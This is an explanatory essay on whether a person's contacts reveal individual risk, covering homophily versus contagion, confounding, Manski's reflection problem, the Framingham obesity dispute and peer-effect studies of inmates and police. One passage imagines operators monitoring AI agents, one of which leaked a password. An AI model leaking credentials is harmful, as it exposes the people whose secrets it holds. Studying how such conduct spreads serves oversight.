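# Can a person's or an AI agent's contacts reveal its individual risk?

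## What does it mean to read risk from a person's contacts?

Network-based risk assessment uses records about a person's contacts to estimate how likely that person is to suffer or do something. Public health officers do a version of this when they trace the contacts of an infected patient, and some police departments have done it with arrest records. Where the method works, it does so because connected people tend to be alike. McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001) reviewed decades of sociological research in *Birds of a Feather* and found this pattern in marriages, friendships and work relations, and even among people who merely appear together in public. In one national survey of Americans, only 8 percent of adults with two or more confidants named one of another race, less than a seventh of the share expected if people chose confidants at random.

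People tend to resemble their contacts, so a fact about one person carries some information about that person's contacts. How that information can be used depends on why they are alike, which the records usually don't show.

### Ties, contacts and peer features

A network consists of nodes and ties. A node can be a person, an account, a company or a computer program, and a tie is a recorded link between two nodes. A person's contacts are the nodes that person has ties to.

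Suppose a police database shows that officers arrested Amir and Bea for the same car theft, Amir and Carl after the same bar fight, and Carl and Dina for the same shoplifting. An analyst links any two people arrested together, so Amir has two contacts (Bea and Carl) and Dina has one (Carl). If someone then shoots Carl, Amir and Dina each have one contact who has been shot.

Amir's own record has not changed and still shows two arrests and no injuries. But the analyst can also compute numbers about Amir from his contacts' records or from his place in the network. One of his two contacts now has a gunshot wound, so the share of his contacts with a gunshot wound rose overnight to one half. That share is one for Dina and zero for Bea, though Bea is only two steps away from Carl. These numbers are peer features, and a risk score that uses them is a relational score.

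Computer scientists call the general task node classification. The survey *Node Classification in Social Networks* (2011) describes a common method that builds a list of features for each node, such as its neighbours' labels, and gives the list to an ordinary classifier. The program can then repeat the process, using the first round of labels to compute features for the second. A feature based on a contact's label may therefore reflect a guess rather than a recorded fact.

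A tie in this database means only that police arrested two people together. Amir and Carl may be old friends, or they may have been fighting each other. Two brothers have no tie if police never arrested them together.

### "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?"

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, begin with this old question from parents. Ian's friend Joey has jumped off a bridge, and Ian, asked whether he would jump too, answers yes. They list six reasons why he might:

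1. Joey's example inspired Ian. This is social contagion, also called influence.
2. Joey gave Ian a parasite that dulls the fear of falling. This is contagion too, by a biological route.
3. The two became friends because both already liked jumping off bridges. This is homophily on the behaviour itself.
4. They met in a thrill-seekers' club with a public membership list. This is homophily on a different trait, but one that a researcher could look up.
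5. They met through a love of roller coasters. It springs from a thrill-seeking temperament that nobody has recorded, and the same temperament sends both of them off bridges. This is latent homophily.
6. Both happen to be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940 while it tears itself apart, and jumping is safer than staying. This is a shared environment.

Contagion means that a contact's state or act changes the individual's later state or act. Homophily means that individuals who are already alike form ties more often. It is latent when the trait they share is missing from the data and also affects the outcome. A shared environment is an outside cause that affects linked individuals together.

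The explanation matters to the parents because it affects what they should do. Restraining Joey helps keep Ian off the bridge if Joey inspires or infects him, but not if the boys are friends because they are alike. In *Return of "Homophily, Contagion, Confounding"*, a plain-language account of the same argument, Shalizi (2010) writes that under homophily the friendship is "just a clue" to what Joey's friend is really like, and the two can spend as much time together as they want. If the bridge is falling down, the parents should focus on the bridge.

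Several of these mechanisms can operate at once, so in practice people usually argue about how much each contributes. The mechanisms also overlap. A dangerous street introduces neighbours to each other and exposes them all to the same gunfire, so it is both a source of ties and a shared environment. Homophily can also arise without anyone preferring people like themselves. McPherson and colleagues distinguish homophily that results from who is available to meet from homophily beyond that level, and they attribute even the second kind partly to schools, workplaces and organisations.

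Here, "homophily" means selection only. Some computer scientists use the word for the resemblance between linked nodes, whatever produced it. *Graph-based semi-supervised learning for relational networks* (2016), for example, defines it as an effect that arises through selection or influence. Finding homophily in that broader sense doesn't show which of the two produced the resemblance.

An older and more damaging habit was to treat the resemblance between people and their friends as evidence of peer influence. McPherson and colleagues recount that by the middle of the twentieth century, a whole line of research did this, starting from the assumption that peer groups shape behaviour, especially among adolescents. But all six explanations predict the same resemblance, so resemblance alone cannot show that peers influenced each other. For example, Shalizi lists being tall for one's age among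 the things that go together in social networks, and friends do not make each other taller. In his notebook *Homophily and Influence in Social Networks*, last updated in 2025, he writes that he is convinced social influence happens and equally convinced that most social-scientific studies of it provide no information, a position he calls an uncomfortable straddle.

### Confounding and identification

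In their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), Miguel Hernán and James Robins introduce confounding with an investigator who wants to know whether one pedestrian's looking up makes others look up. She finds that when one pedestrian looks up, a second tends to do so as well, but also that pedestrians look up when they hear a thunderous noise overhead. She therefore cannot tell whether the second pedestrian was reacting to the first or to the noise. In confounding, a common cause produces an association between two things, and that association gets mixed up with any effect one has on the other. Hernán and Robins insist that the association is real, rejecting the older habit of calling it "spurious", but it does not measure the effect.

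Investigators can correct for confounding if their data include the common cause. For example, an investigator who had logged every loud noise could compare pedestrians only in quiet moments. Correction is harder when nobody recorded the common cause. The question is then whether the effect is identified, meaning that unlimited data of the same kind would determine its size under stated assumptions.

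Shalizi and Thomas call an effect identifiable if any two causal processes that differ in the size of the effect also generate different patterns of observable data. If two processes with different amounts of contagion generate the same pattern, a larger sample shows that pattern more precisely but doesn't help us choose between them. Similarly, suppose someone weighs himself every morning while holding his cat and writes down only the total. However many mornings he does this, he can't work out the cat's weight, because a heavier man with a lighter cat could produce the same total. If he also knew his own weight, he could subtract it.

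They then prove that contagion is in this position whenever latent homophily is present and the researcher makes no strong further assumptions. *Sensitivity Bounds and Conservative Inference for Contagion under Latent Homophily* (Clark, 2026) still describes the choice between the two explanations as a long-standing problem, and *Identification and Estimation of Treatment Effects from Network Data* (Liu, 2026) calls confounding by homophily the central difficulty in research on contagion.

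### Four different questions

The claim that a person's contacts "reveal" risk could mean any of four things. Here, *Y* is the individual's later outcome, *R* is the individual's own record, and *C* is a peer feature, such as whether any contact has already had the outcome.

1. Do the contacts' records predict the individual's outcome? This compares the rate of *Y* among people with *C* and people without it.
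2. Do they add anything to the own record? This makes the same comparison, but only between people with the same *R*.
3. Would changing a contact's state change the individual's outcome? This compares the rate of *Y* if somebody stepped in and brought *C* about with the rate if somebody stepped in and prevented it.
4. Do they show anything that the individual has done? This is about a past act, and *Y* does not come into it.

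*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) argues that researchers in many fields confuse causal explanation with prediction and assume that a model that explains well must also predict well. Shmueli and a colleague searched 1,072 papers from two leading information systems journals and found 52 empirical papers that made predictive claims, of which seven had properly built or tested a predictive model.

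An invented population shows how much the answers can differ. It has 1,000 people, 200 of whom are thrill-seekers. Thrill-seekers befriend one another, so 150 of the 200 have a friend who has ever jumped off a bridge, compared with 80 of the other 800. This year, 20 percent of thrill-seekers and 2.5 percent of everyone else jump. In this example, a friend's jump has no effect on anyone.

| | A friend has jumped | No friend has jumped |
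| --- | --- | --- |
| Thrill-seekers | 30 of 150 jump (20%) | 10 of 50 jump (20%) |
| Everyone else | 2 of 80 jump (2.5%) | 18 of 720 jump (2.5%) |
| All | 32 of 230 jump (13.9%) | 28 of 770 jump (3.6%) |

People whose friends have jumped are almost four times as likely to jump, so friends' records predict a person's risk well, even though restraining all those friends would save nobody. How much these records add to the person's own record depends on what that record contains. They add nothing if it includes a complete membership list for the thrill-seekers' club, as the first two rows show, but a great deal if it is blank. A relational score can therefore look most useful when an agency knows least about the person, and that usefulness is not evidence of contagion.

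Hernán and Robins give a real-world example. Carrying a cigarette lighter predicts lung cancer because smokers carry lighters, but it doesn't predict lung cancer among nonsmokers. Lighters don't cause cancer, so confiscating them would not prevent it.

If the contacts add nothing once the person's own record is known, that does not rule out contagion either, as another example from the same textbook shows. Suppose aspirin lowers the risk of heart disease only by making blood platelets less prone to clump. Once a doctor knows how a patient's platelets behave, learning whether the patient takes aspirin does not improve the forecast, even though aspirin lowers the risk. Similarly, if Joey talked Ian into his first jump five years ago and Ian has been jumping ever since, Ian's own record may already contain the full effect of Joey's influence, in which case Joey's record adds nothing to the forecast.

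Only the third question asks for the effect of a contact on the individual, and so only the third runs into the identification problem. Many decisions do not need it. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, contrast a policymaker in a drought who wonders whether to pay for a rain dance with one who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella. The first has to know whether dances cause rain. The second needs only the chance of rain. They write the value of a decision *X*₀, with payoff π and outcome *Y*, as

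dπ/d*X*₀ = ∂π/∂*X*₀ + (∂π/∂*Y*)(∂*Y*/∂*X*₀).

The first term is the action's direct value, which depends on *Y* and so requires a prediction of *Y*. The second is the value the action produces by changing *Y*, which requires a causal estimate. The second term is zero for umbrellas because they do not affect rain, and the first is zero for rain dances because their only use is to bring rain.

Ian's parents face both kinds of decision. Buying accident insurance is like taking an umbrella, because they need only a good estimate of the chance that Ian jumps. It doesn't matter whether Joey's record improves that estimate through contagion or homophily. Locking Joey in his room for Ian's sake is like a rain dance, because its value to Ian depends on whether Joey influences him. Sending Ian to a counsellor falls somewhere in between, as do most real programmes. The parents want to know how likely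 Ian is to jump and whether counselling works on boys like him. The second question is causal, but it is about counselling, and an experiment could answer it without settling whether Joey influences Ian.

The fourth question is the easiest to confuse with prediction. In the table, 198 of the 230 people whose friends have jumped do not jump this year, and all 230 have the same value of the peer feature. A better score would reduce the 198, but it would still be a forecast. Evidence that someone did something is normally a trace left by the act, which would be absent or less likely if the act had not happened. Carl's gunshot wound is not a trace of anything Dina did unless she was involved in the shooting, and an investigator would need a witness or a weapon to show that. Her tie to Carl comes from her own arrest, which may be evidence of shoplifting, but that arrest is already on her record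 and Carl's wound adds nothing to it.

All four questions apply in the same form to people in police data and to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks and exchange messages with people and with one another. These messages are logged, and each one can count as a tie. An operator might learn that an agent has been exchanging messages with another agent that leaked a password. She can then ask whether agents with such contacts leak more often than others, whether knowing about the contact would improve a forecast made from the agent's own log, whether shutting down the other agent would change what this one does, and whether this one has leaked anything.

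## Why can observational data not separate contagion from homophily?

To find out whether Joey influences Ian, an experimenter could make Joey jump off the bridge on randomly chosen days and count how often Ian follows. Observational data include no such intervention, only records of who jumped, when, and who was friends with whom. Shalizi and Thomas prove that such records cannot determine the amount of contagion under latent homophily. Their proof is short, and the main step is drawing the right diagram.

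### A path that runs through the friendship

The diagram is a causal graph. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first variable directly affects the second. For Ian (*i*) and Joey (*j*), the variables are:

- *X*ᵢ and *X*ⱼ, the boys' hidden traits, such as how much each of them likes thrills;
- *A*ᵢⱼ, the tie, which is 1 if Ian considers Joey a friend and 0 if he doesn't;
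- *Y*ᵢ(*t*−1) and *Y*ᵢ(*t*), whether Ian jumped yesterday and whether he jumps today, and the same two variables for Joey.

Arrows from both boys' traits to the tie represent homophily. Arrows also run from each boy's trait to his own jumps on both days, and from his jump yesterday to his jump today. There may also be an arrow from Joey's jump yesterday to Ian's jump today, which represents contagion and can exist only if the two are friends. The researcher wants to know how strong the contagion is.

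Suppose there is no such arrow. Joey's jump yesterday still helps to predict Ian's jump today. It suggests that Joey likes thrills, the friendship then suggests that Ian does too, and people who like thrills jump more. In the graph, this inference follows the path

*Y*ⱼ(*t*−1) ← *X*ⱼ → *A*ᵢⱼ ← *X*ᵢ → *Y*ᵢ(*t*).

The tie is in the middle of this path, with an arrow pointing into it from each side. Statisticians call such a variable a collider. Holding a common cause fixed removes the association between its effects, as with the loud noise and the pedestrians. But when we look only at cases in which a collider has a certain value, its causes become related even if they are unrelated in the population. *7.5 Covariates*, a page of online teaching material, retells an example by the sociologists Felix Elwert and Christopher Winship. Suppose talent and beauty are unrelated, and either one can make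 someone a Hollywood star. A star who lacks talent must be beautiful, so talent and beauty are related among stars even though neither affects the other.

A study of friends selects its cases in the same way. One person's temperament helps predict another's if the two are friends, but not if we pick them at random. Contagion travels only along ties, so researchers look at linked pairs, and selecting those pairs creates a correlation between the friends' temperaments.

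Including people who are not linked doesn't separate contagion from homophily. Clark considers comparing people who have an affected contact with everyone else. Having an affected contact requires a tie, so this comparison also picks up whatever hidden traits produced the tie. Clark also considers comparing all pairs, whether or not they are tied. That ratio is usually close to 1, since almost any two people in a large network are strangers, and it can still mix contagion with homophily and other shared social structure.

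### Two types of people and no contagion

An invented population shows how large the resulting association can be. Half of its people are high-risk and half are low-risk, but nobody has recorded who is which. In each period, a high-risk person has a 30% chance of an event such as an injury, and a low-risk person has a 5% chance. Ninety percent of ties join two people of the same type. Nobody's event affects anybody else.

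The table covers 40,000 pairs, each made up of an individual and a contact. In the first period, 6,000 of the 20,000 high-risk contacts have an event, and so do 1,000 of the 20,000 low-risk contacts. High-risk individuals make up 90% of those tied to the 6,000 high-risk contacts and 10% of those tied to the 1,000 low-risk contacts, or 5,500 in total. The figures for the other 33,000 contacts are calculated the same way.

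| | Contact had an event | Contact had no event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs | 7,000 | 33,000 |
| High-risk individuals (hidden) | 5,500 | 14,500 |
| Low-risk individuals (hidden) | 1,500 | 18,500 |
| Individuals with an event in the next period | 1,650 + 75 = 1,725 | 4,350 + 925 = 5,275 |
| Individual's risk | 24.6% | 16.0% |

An individual whose contact had an event is 1.54 times as likely to have one. If someone had prevented all 7,000 of the contacts' events, the individuals tied to those contacts would still be 5,500 high-risk people and 1,500 low-risk people, and 1,725 of them would still have an event.

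In a second hypothetical population, everyone is alike and contagion is real. An individual's risk is 16.0% if the contact had no event and 24.6% if the contact had one. Contacts have events at the same overall rate as before, 17.5%. A researcher who tabulates 40,000 pairs from this population will get the same numbers as before in every row she can see. But here, preventing the contacts' events would prevent about 600 of the 1,725 events that follow them.

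More information about each person might distinguish these two particular populations, because people who have had one event are more likely to have another in the first population but, as described, not in the second. But a defender of contagion could revise the second population by assuming that an event also raises a person's own later risk. Shalizi and Thomas proved that, without further assumptions, extra data of this kind do not generally separate contagion from homophily.

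### Why the usual controls leave the path open

Comparing only individuals with the same past does not remove the association between a contact's event and an individual's later risk. In the first population, individuals who had an event in the first period have a 28.9% risk in the next period if their contact also had an event and a 25.6% risk if not. For individuals who had no event, the risks are 23.2% and 14.2%, a ratio of 1.64, which is larger than the ratio before the adjustment. One period is a poor guide to a person's type, because 70% of high-risk people have no event in it. The contact's record therefore still adds information about the person's type.

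A long enough history would solve the problem in this example because the types and their risks never change. Fifty periods of someone's events would nearly reveal that person's type. But in Shalizi and Thomas's graph, a hidden trait may affect today's outcome differently from yesterday's, as a weakness for gambling might once a casino opens. The arrow from the trait to today's outcome doesn't pass through yesterday's outcome, so holding yesterday's outcome fixed doesn't block it. For the same reason, Clark rejects giving each person a separate baseline rate. A baseline absorbs a person's average level, but the problem comes from which pairs are linked.

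Adjusting for observed traits works only if they capture enough of the hidden one. Shalizi and Thomas show that it is sufficient for them to capture either everything through which the hidden trait affects behaviour or everything through which it affects ties. If Ian and Joey could have met only through the thrill-seekers' club, for example, adjusting for club membership would be enough. But it is hard to know whether a list of traits is complete. Sinan Aral, Lev Muchnik and Arun Sundararajan matched users of an instant messaging service on 46 characteristics to separate influence from homophily in the adoption of a new product. Shalizi and Thomas praise the study but point out that its estimate of influence may still include homophily on a characteristic that was not among the 46.

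Adding a third person to the graph doesn't separate contagion from homophily either. Suppose Kevin is friends with Ian but not with Joey. Kevin's behaviour may provide another clue to Ian's temperament, but the path from Joey through the friendship to Ian is still there. Letting friendships or traits change over time also doesn't help.

Assuming that all the relationships are straight lines is not enough either. Under that assumption, with no contagion at all, a regression of the individual's outcome on the contact's past outcome has the standardised coefficient

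ρ(*X*ⱼ, *Y*ⱼ) × ρ(*X*ᵢ, *X*ⱼ | tie) × ρ(*X*ᵢ, *Y*ᵢ).

The outer factors measure how strongly the trait goes with behaviour, and the middle one measures how alike linked people are. In the two-type population, the correlation between type and event is 0.329, and the correlation between the types of linked people is 0.8. The product, 0.329 × 0.8 × 0.329, is 0.087, which matches the gap of 8.7 percentage points between the two unrounded risks. Someone who sees only the 0.087 can't recover the three factors or rule out that contagion produced some of it.

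This problem arises only if a hidden trait affects both who forms ties and their later outcomes. *Contagion, Confounding, and Causality* concludes that such latent homophily is probably quite common in political network data. It considers whether democracy spreads between countries with diplomatic ties, where any unmeasured cultural, economic or security factor that affects both the ties and the later regimes would confound the answer.

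The theorem still allows for limits on how much of an association homophily can explain. If every tie in the two-type population joined people of the same type, the ratio would rise only from 1.54 to 1.69. Someone who was sure that no hidden trait separated people more sharply than the one in this example could attribute a ratio of 3 partly to contagion. Sensitivity analysis builds on this reasoning, but the confidence about the hidden trait has to come from outside the data.

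### Does obesity spread between friends?

The best-known dispute of this kind began with *The Spread of Obesity in a Large Social Network over 32 Years* (2007), by the physician Nicholas Christakis and the political scientist James Fowler. They used data from the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed people from a Massachusetts town since 1948. To avoid losing touch with participants, the study's staff had asked each of them to name a close friend who would know where to find them. Christakis and Fowler digitized the handwritten records of their answers, along with the records of relatives, to build a network of 12,067 people observed between 1971 and 2003.

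Christakis and Fowler reported that a person's chance of becoming obese rose by 57% if someone they had named as a friend became obese in the same interval (95% confidence interval 6% to 123%). The increase was 40% for siblings and 37% for spouses. They found no effect between immediate neighbours, and friends and relatives who lived hundreds of miles away appeared to matter as much as those nearby. This is evidence against explaining the pattern by a shared local environment, such as a new fast food restaurant down the street.

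To address homophily, Christakis and Fowler used a regression that predicted a person's obesity at one examination from the person's obesity at the previous examination, the friend's obesity at both, and the person's age, sex and education. They argued that the person's earlier obesity would account for genes and other stable dispositions, and that the friend's earlier obesity would account for obese people's tendency to befriend one another. The two-type example shows that neither adjustment accounts for a hidden trait that affects friendships and also directly affects later weight gain. In *Social Contagion Theory* (2011), a review of their work, they acknowledge that the model assumes no homophily beyond the recorded variables.

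Christakis and Fowler also argued for contagion from the direction of friendships, an argument that Shalizi has called one of the most challenging things for him and Thomas to deal with. In the data, Ian may name Joey as a friend when Joey does not name Ian. Christakis and Fowler reasoned that people imitate those they esteem, so Joey should influence Ian more than Ian influences Joey. If an outside cause made both gain weight, its effect should not depend on who had named whom. The data fitted their prediction. When two people had named each other, the risk for one was 171% higher if the other was obese. When only Joey had named Ian, there was no statistically meaningful relationship between Joey's obesity and Ian's risk.

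Shalizi and Thomas answered with a simulation that produces this asymmetry even though nobody's behaviour depends on anyone else's. Each of 400 people has a hidden trait *X* between 0 and 1, and people with similar traits are more likely to be acquainted. Each person then names one acquaintance as a friend, with some preference for those near the middle of the scale. Everyone's behaviour starts at (*X* − 0.5)³ plus a little noise, and rises at each of two later steps by 0.4*X* plus noise.

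If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, Joey is probably nearer the middle of the trait's range. The cubic curve is flat in the middle and steep at the ends, so the same small difference in the trait usually produces a larger difference in the outcome for Ian than for Joey. This makes the two directions of prediction differ. Over 5,000 runs, the average coefficient was 0.026 for predicting the person who named a friend from that friend, and 0.002 for the reverse. In about 77% of the runs, the difference had the sign that Christakis and Fowler would expect from influence, compared with about half if there were no bias.

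This doesn't show that the asymmetry in Framingham arose in the same way. That would require that people who are named differ systematically from those who name them, and that the slope of the relation between trait and behaviour varies along the scale. Christakis and Fowler reply that these conditions are unlikely to hold to a large extent in real social systems. They also object that Shalizi and Thomas never measured the size of the bias, and they cite simulations by Iwashyna and colleagues in which a regression like theirs detected influence reliably even when friends chose each other on an unobserved trait. I think the simulations are some evidence against the idea that latent homophily always ruins such regressions, but that evidence depends on the simulated trait resembling the real one, which nobody can check.

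The fitted coefficients raise a separate doubt. Thomas (2012), in *The Social Contagion Hypothesis*, found that the obesity model for mutual friends has a coefficient of 1.19 on the friend's current obesity and −1.25 on the friend's obesity at the previous examination. A friend who was obese at both examinations therefore contributes almost nothing (1.19 − 1.25 = −0.06). Thomas argues that if the earlier term only accounted for homophily, its coefficient should be positive. Christakis and Fowler interpret their model as describing changes in a friend's weight, and the numbers fit that interpretation, with a coefficient of 1.19 on the change and −0.06 on the starting level. But the evidence is then that friends changed together between two examinations, often several years apart. The data don't show who changed first, and a shared environment could also make friends change together.

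Hans Noel and Brendan Nyhan identified another source of bias in *The “Unfriending” Problem* (2010). They simulated networks in which friendships between unlike people were more likely to end. The remaining friends were unusually similar, so the Christakis-Fowler model overestimated influence. Christakis and Fowler answer that friendships in Framingham changed too little for this to matter much. Ethan Cohen-Cole and Jason Fletcher applied a similar regression to American adolescents and found apparent contagion in acne, headaches and height. Christakis and Fowler object that the acne and headache results missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and that teenagers might really influence how their friends report or treat such complaints. *Can longitudinal generalized estimating equation models distinguish network influence and homophily?* states that the obesity work has drawn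 numerous critiques, none of which has convinced the entire research community.

The 57% figure is therefore hard to use as a measurement of contagion. It might be roughly right, but the regression measures how much one friend's weight affects another's only if the assumption about hidden traits is true.

### Copying can make an irrelevant trait look important

Besides the problem of hidden traits that look like contagion, Shalizi and Thomas show that contagion can make a trait look like a cause of behaviour when the trait has no effect on it.

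Their second simulation has people of two visible types, with ties mostly within a type. A coin toss gives each person one of two starting opinions, red or black. At every step, a randomly chosen person picks a random neighbour and copies that neighbour's opinion, or very occasionally takes the opposite one. Type plays no part in this rule. Yet after enough steps, one opinion usually dominates among one type and the other opinion among the other type, because people mostly copy neighbours of their own type. In a regression of opinion on type, the effect of type is statistically significant. The association is much weaker in a comparison network where ties form regardless of type.

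Chance determines which opinion goes with which type. In one run, the association became significant in one direction and later in the other. A forecaster could make good use of the association for a while, but could not foresee the reversal from the types alone.

Because observational data cannot separate contagion from homophily, individual features are as hard to interpret as peer features. Suppose that people who left school early are more likely to carry a gun. Leaving school may have led them to carry one, or gun carrying may have spread among people who happened to know one another from the same streets. A risk score that leaves out the contacts' records may therefore still reflect the contacts' influence through the apparent effect of the individual's traits.

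### The reflection problem

Economists met a related problem earlier. Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, asked whether data on behaviour can show that the average behaviour of a group influences its members. His 1991 working paper of the same title uses the example of a teenager who may drop out of high school. The effect is endogenous if the decision depends on how many others at the school drop out, and contextual if it depends on those students' characteristics, such as their families' incomes. Manski (2006) also describes correlated effects, which a shared environment produces.

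A simplified model makes the difficulty visible. Let *y* be a pupil's tendency to drop out, *z* the pupil's own disadvantage, *m* the school's average of *y*, and *z̄* its average of *z*. Then

*y* = β*m* + δ*z̄* + γ*z* + *u*,

where β is the endogenous effect, δ the contextual effect, γ the effect of the pupil's own disadvantage, and *u* everything else, which averages to zero. Averaging both sides over the school gives *m* = β*m* + (δ + γ)*z̄*, and so *m* = (δ + γ)*z̄*/(1 − β) as long as β is not 1. The school's average behaviour is completely determined by its average disadvantage. Putting this back into the first equation gives

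*y* = [(βγ + δ)/(1 − β)]*z̄* + γ*z* + *u*.

A researcher can estimate γ and the whole bracket, but not β and δ separately. Suppose both estimates equal 1. Then β could be 0.5 and δ could be 0, in which case persuading some pupils to stay makes their schoolmates more likely to stay. But β could also be 0 and δ could be 1, in which case persuading those pupils has no effect on their schoolmates. The name "reflection problem" fits because the group's average behaviour reflects its members' behaviour like a mirror, so seeing the two move together does not show whether the average affects the members.

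Manski also found that researchers cannot tell from behaviour which groups matter to people. Suppose a researcher tries to explain achievement using each student's ability and ethnicity. If she assumes that students compare themselves with others of the same ability and ethnicity, the data are consistent with achievement following the group and ability having no direct effect. If she assumes that only ethnicity defines the group, the same data are consistent with no group influence.

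Manski's difficulty does not depend on a hidden trait. It remains even when *u* is unrelated to everything else in the model, because it comes from using a group's average to explain the behaviour that makes up the average. Shalizi and Thomas study individual ties and put the contact's outcome before the individual's. Their graph shows that even with this detail, observational data cannot separate contagion from homophily when a hidden trait affects both ties and behaviour.

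*Causal Peer Effect Analysis with Irreversible Decisions* (2025) uses the order in which people adopt something to separate social influence from differences in their baseline rates. This fails if everyone is connected to everyone else, because the first adoption exposes all the others, leaving no unexposed people from whom to estimate the baseline rate. It can work in a sparse network or one with separate blocks. Even then, separating endogenous effects from contextual or correlated ones requires more information. Arrest records include ties and dates, but rarely the temperaments, quarrels and friendships that led two people to the same incident.

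## Which research designs can separate them, and on what assumptions?

Because nobody recorded Ian's temperament, more data of the same kind won't show how much Joey influences him. It would help if Ian's friends were assigned at random, because his temperament then couldn't affect who they are. Otherwise, researchers may find something in the data that can stand in for temperament, or they may be able to argue that no plausible effect of temperament is large enough to explain what they see. Each approach needs its own assumption, and some of these assumptions are much easier to believe than others.

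### Letting chance choose the contacts

*Longitudinal analysis of large social networks*, a study of the Framingham friendships, describes the ideal experiment but calls it infeasible in real-world settings. Researchers would randomly assign pairs of people to be friends or strangers, alter their health, and follow everyone for years.

Studies of randomly assigned college roommates come fairly close to separating them. *Building Criminal Capital behind Bars* (Bayer, Hjalmarsson and Pozen, 2007) summarises one such study of drinking, by the economists Michael Kremer and Dan Levy. Men whose assigned roommate drank before college had grade averages a quarter of a point lower than men whose roommate did not. Among men who had themselves drunk frequently before college, the gap was a full point. A shared fondness for drinking can't explain this pattern, because the men did not choose each other.

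In Florida, a judge sets each young offender's risk level and the Department of Juvenile Justice then picks a programme, so assignment isn't random, and burglars may live with other burglars because the system placed them together. To avoid this problem, Bayer and colleagues used the turnover within each facility. A youth who arrives in March overlaps with different people from one who arrives in September, and neither chooses the date. The data cover 8,216 youths whom Florida released from 169 facilities between July 1997 and June 1999.

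For each youth, Bayer and colleagues computed a peer feature *P*, the share of fellow inmates with a record of a given crime, weighted by the number of days they overlapped. In simplified form, their regression for burglary is

*R* = β₀*BP* + β₁(1 − *B*)*P* + μ + other controls + error.

Here *R* is 1 if the youth faces a new burglary charge within a year of release, and *B* is 1 if the youth already had a burglary record on arrival. The term μ is a baseline that differs between facilities and, within each facility, between youths with and without a burglary record. It accounts for whatever makes one facility's population worse than another's, so the only remaining comparison is between youths in the same facility at different times.

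The estimate of β₀ was 0.19, so a rise of one standard deviation in *P* (0.16) increases a burglar's chance of a new burglary charge by about 3 percentage points, from 13.6% to 16.6%. For serious drug offences, the same calculation gives a rise from 28.5% to 31.6%. But β₁ was indistinguishable from zero in all ten crime categories that the study examined, so there is no sign that living with burglars led anyone who was not already a burglar to commit burglary.

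All this depends on the arrival date being as good as random with respect to who is already inside. Bayer and colleagues partly tested this by forecasting each youth's reoffending from age, record, neighbourhood and other characteristics, then checking whether youths with worse forecasts also had worse peers. Across facilities, the two were correlated for nearly every crime. Within facilities, most of the correlations shrank by a factor of ten to a hundred, and only one of twenty remained statistically significant. Accomplices also did not seem to arrive together. Among youths released from a facility within a week of each other, 2.8% came from the same postcode, compared with 2.7% among everyone released from it.

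This kind of test covers only recorded traits. An unrecorded trait, such as temperament, could still bias the result, but only if it was correlated with arrival date. That leaves much less room for bias than in Framingham, where people chose their friends. The more serious limits concern what the study measured. The outcome is a charge, so a youth who learned from others how to avoid arrest would count as a success. Because *P* describes what the others had done before, the study can't separate the effect of their past behaviour from that of their later behaviour. Bayer and colleagues recognise this as Manski's problem and assume that the effect comes from the others' past behaviour.

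### Correlations that random assignment does not remove

The economist Joshua Angrist warned in *The Perils of Peer Effects* (2014) that even with randomly assigned peers, some correlations between people and their groups are mechanical. The crudest comes from regressing each person's outcome on the group's average outcome. Suppose two students in one room score 2 and 4, and two in another score 5 and 9. The room averages are 3 and 7, and regressing the four scores on those averages gives a slope of exactly 1. Any other scores would give the same slope, because each room's average is calculated from the same scores it is used to predict.

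Leaving each student out of her own average removes this identity. But the slope still includes the effects of everything roommates share after they move in, because random assignment rules out homophily here but not a shared environment. If a broken heater keeps both roommates awake and their grades fall, the effect of the cold will look like influence in a regression of one roommate's grades on the other's.

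Bayer and colleagues avoided the heater problem by using what the peers were like before they met. A smaller problem remains because nobody can be their own roommate. If two high-risk and two low-risk people pair up at random, each high-risk person has one possible high-risk roommate and two possible low-risk ones, so the roommate is low-risk two times out of three. In small groups, this makes people's own risk and their peers' risk negatively related, which can hide real influence.

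Angrist's advice is to look for designs in which something changes the peers without touching the individual.

### Is police misconduct contagious?

Holz, Rivera and Ba tried to approximate that condition with Chicago police officers in *Peer Effects in Police Use of Force*. Applicants who pass the entrance exam get a lottery number and enter the academy in roughly that order, so they don't choose their classmates. The department spreads them across the city after training. Holz and colleagues looked at officers whose former classmates now worked in other districts, so that a local surge in violence would not affect both the officer and the classmates. They compared officers who had a classmate who had just been injured by a suspect with other officers in the same district.

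In the week after such an injury, the classmates were 7% more likely to use force and 10% more likely to injure a civilian. Complaints of false arrest and improper search also rose. The effect was gone after about two weeks, which Holz and colleagues take as evidence of an emotional reaction. This is contagion in the sense that one officer's injury changed how other officers behaved. But it doesn't show misconduct spreading between officers, and the researchers found no sign that officers imitate their classmates' use of force.

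The evidence on misconduct itself comes from weaker designs. *Network Exposure and Excessive Use of Force* studied complaints against Chicago officers. According to Pacific Standard's *Abusive Behavior May Be Contagious Among Police*, officers who had worked with colleagues accused of excessive force were more likely to draw such complaints later. The study's senior author, the sociologist Andrew Papachristos, suggested that taking accused officers off the street for a while might limit their colleagues' exposure. That would protect the colleagues only if misconduct spreads between officers. The comparison can't establish this, because officers who work together also share a beat and its dangers, and may have sought each other out.

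Simpson and Kirk (2022), in *Is Police Misconduct Contagious?*, criticised earlier research for defining ties between officers in unusual ways. Some studies linked officers only through joint misconduct, which left out everyone with a clean record, and others linked officers who had merely shared a manager. Simpson and Kirk instead used the Dallas police department's records of 1,165,136 emergency calls in 2013 and 2014. They counted two of the 3,475 officers as tied on a given day if both answered the same call and no more than five officers went to it.

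Their peer feature counts the calls an officer shared with colleagues who committed a punished offence that same day, and the count decays by 5% a day. Each additional such call was associated with a 19% lower rate of misconduct by the officer (rate ratio 0.811, *p* = 0.197). These figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.59 to 1.11, so the data are compatible with a substantial deterrent effect, no effect, or a small harmful one.

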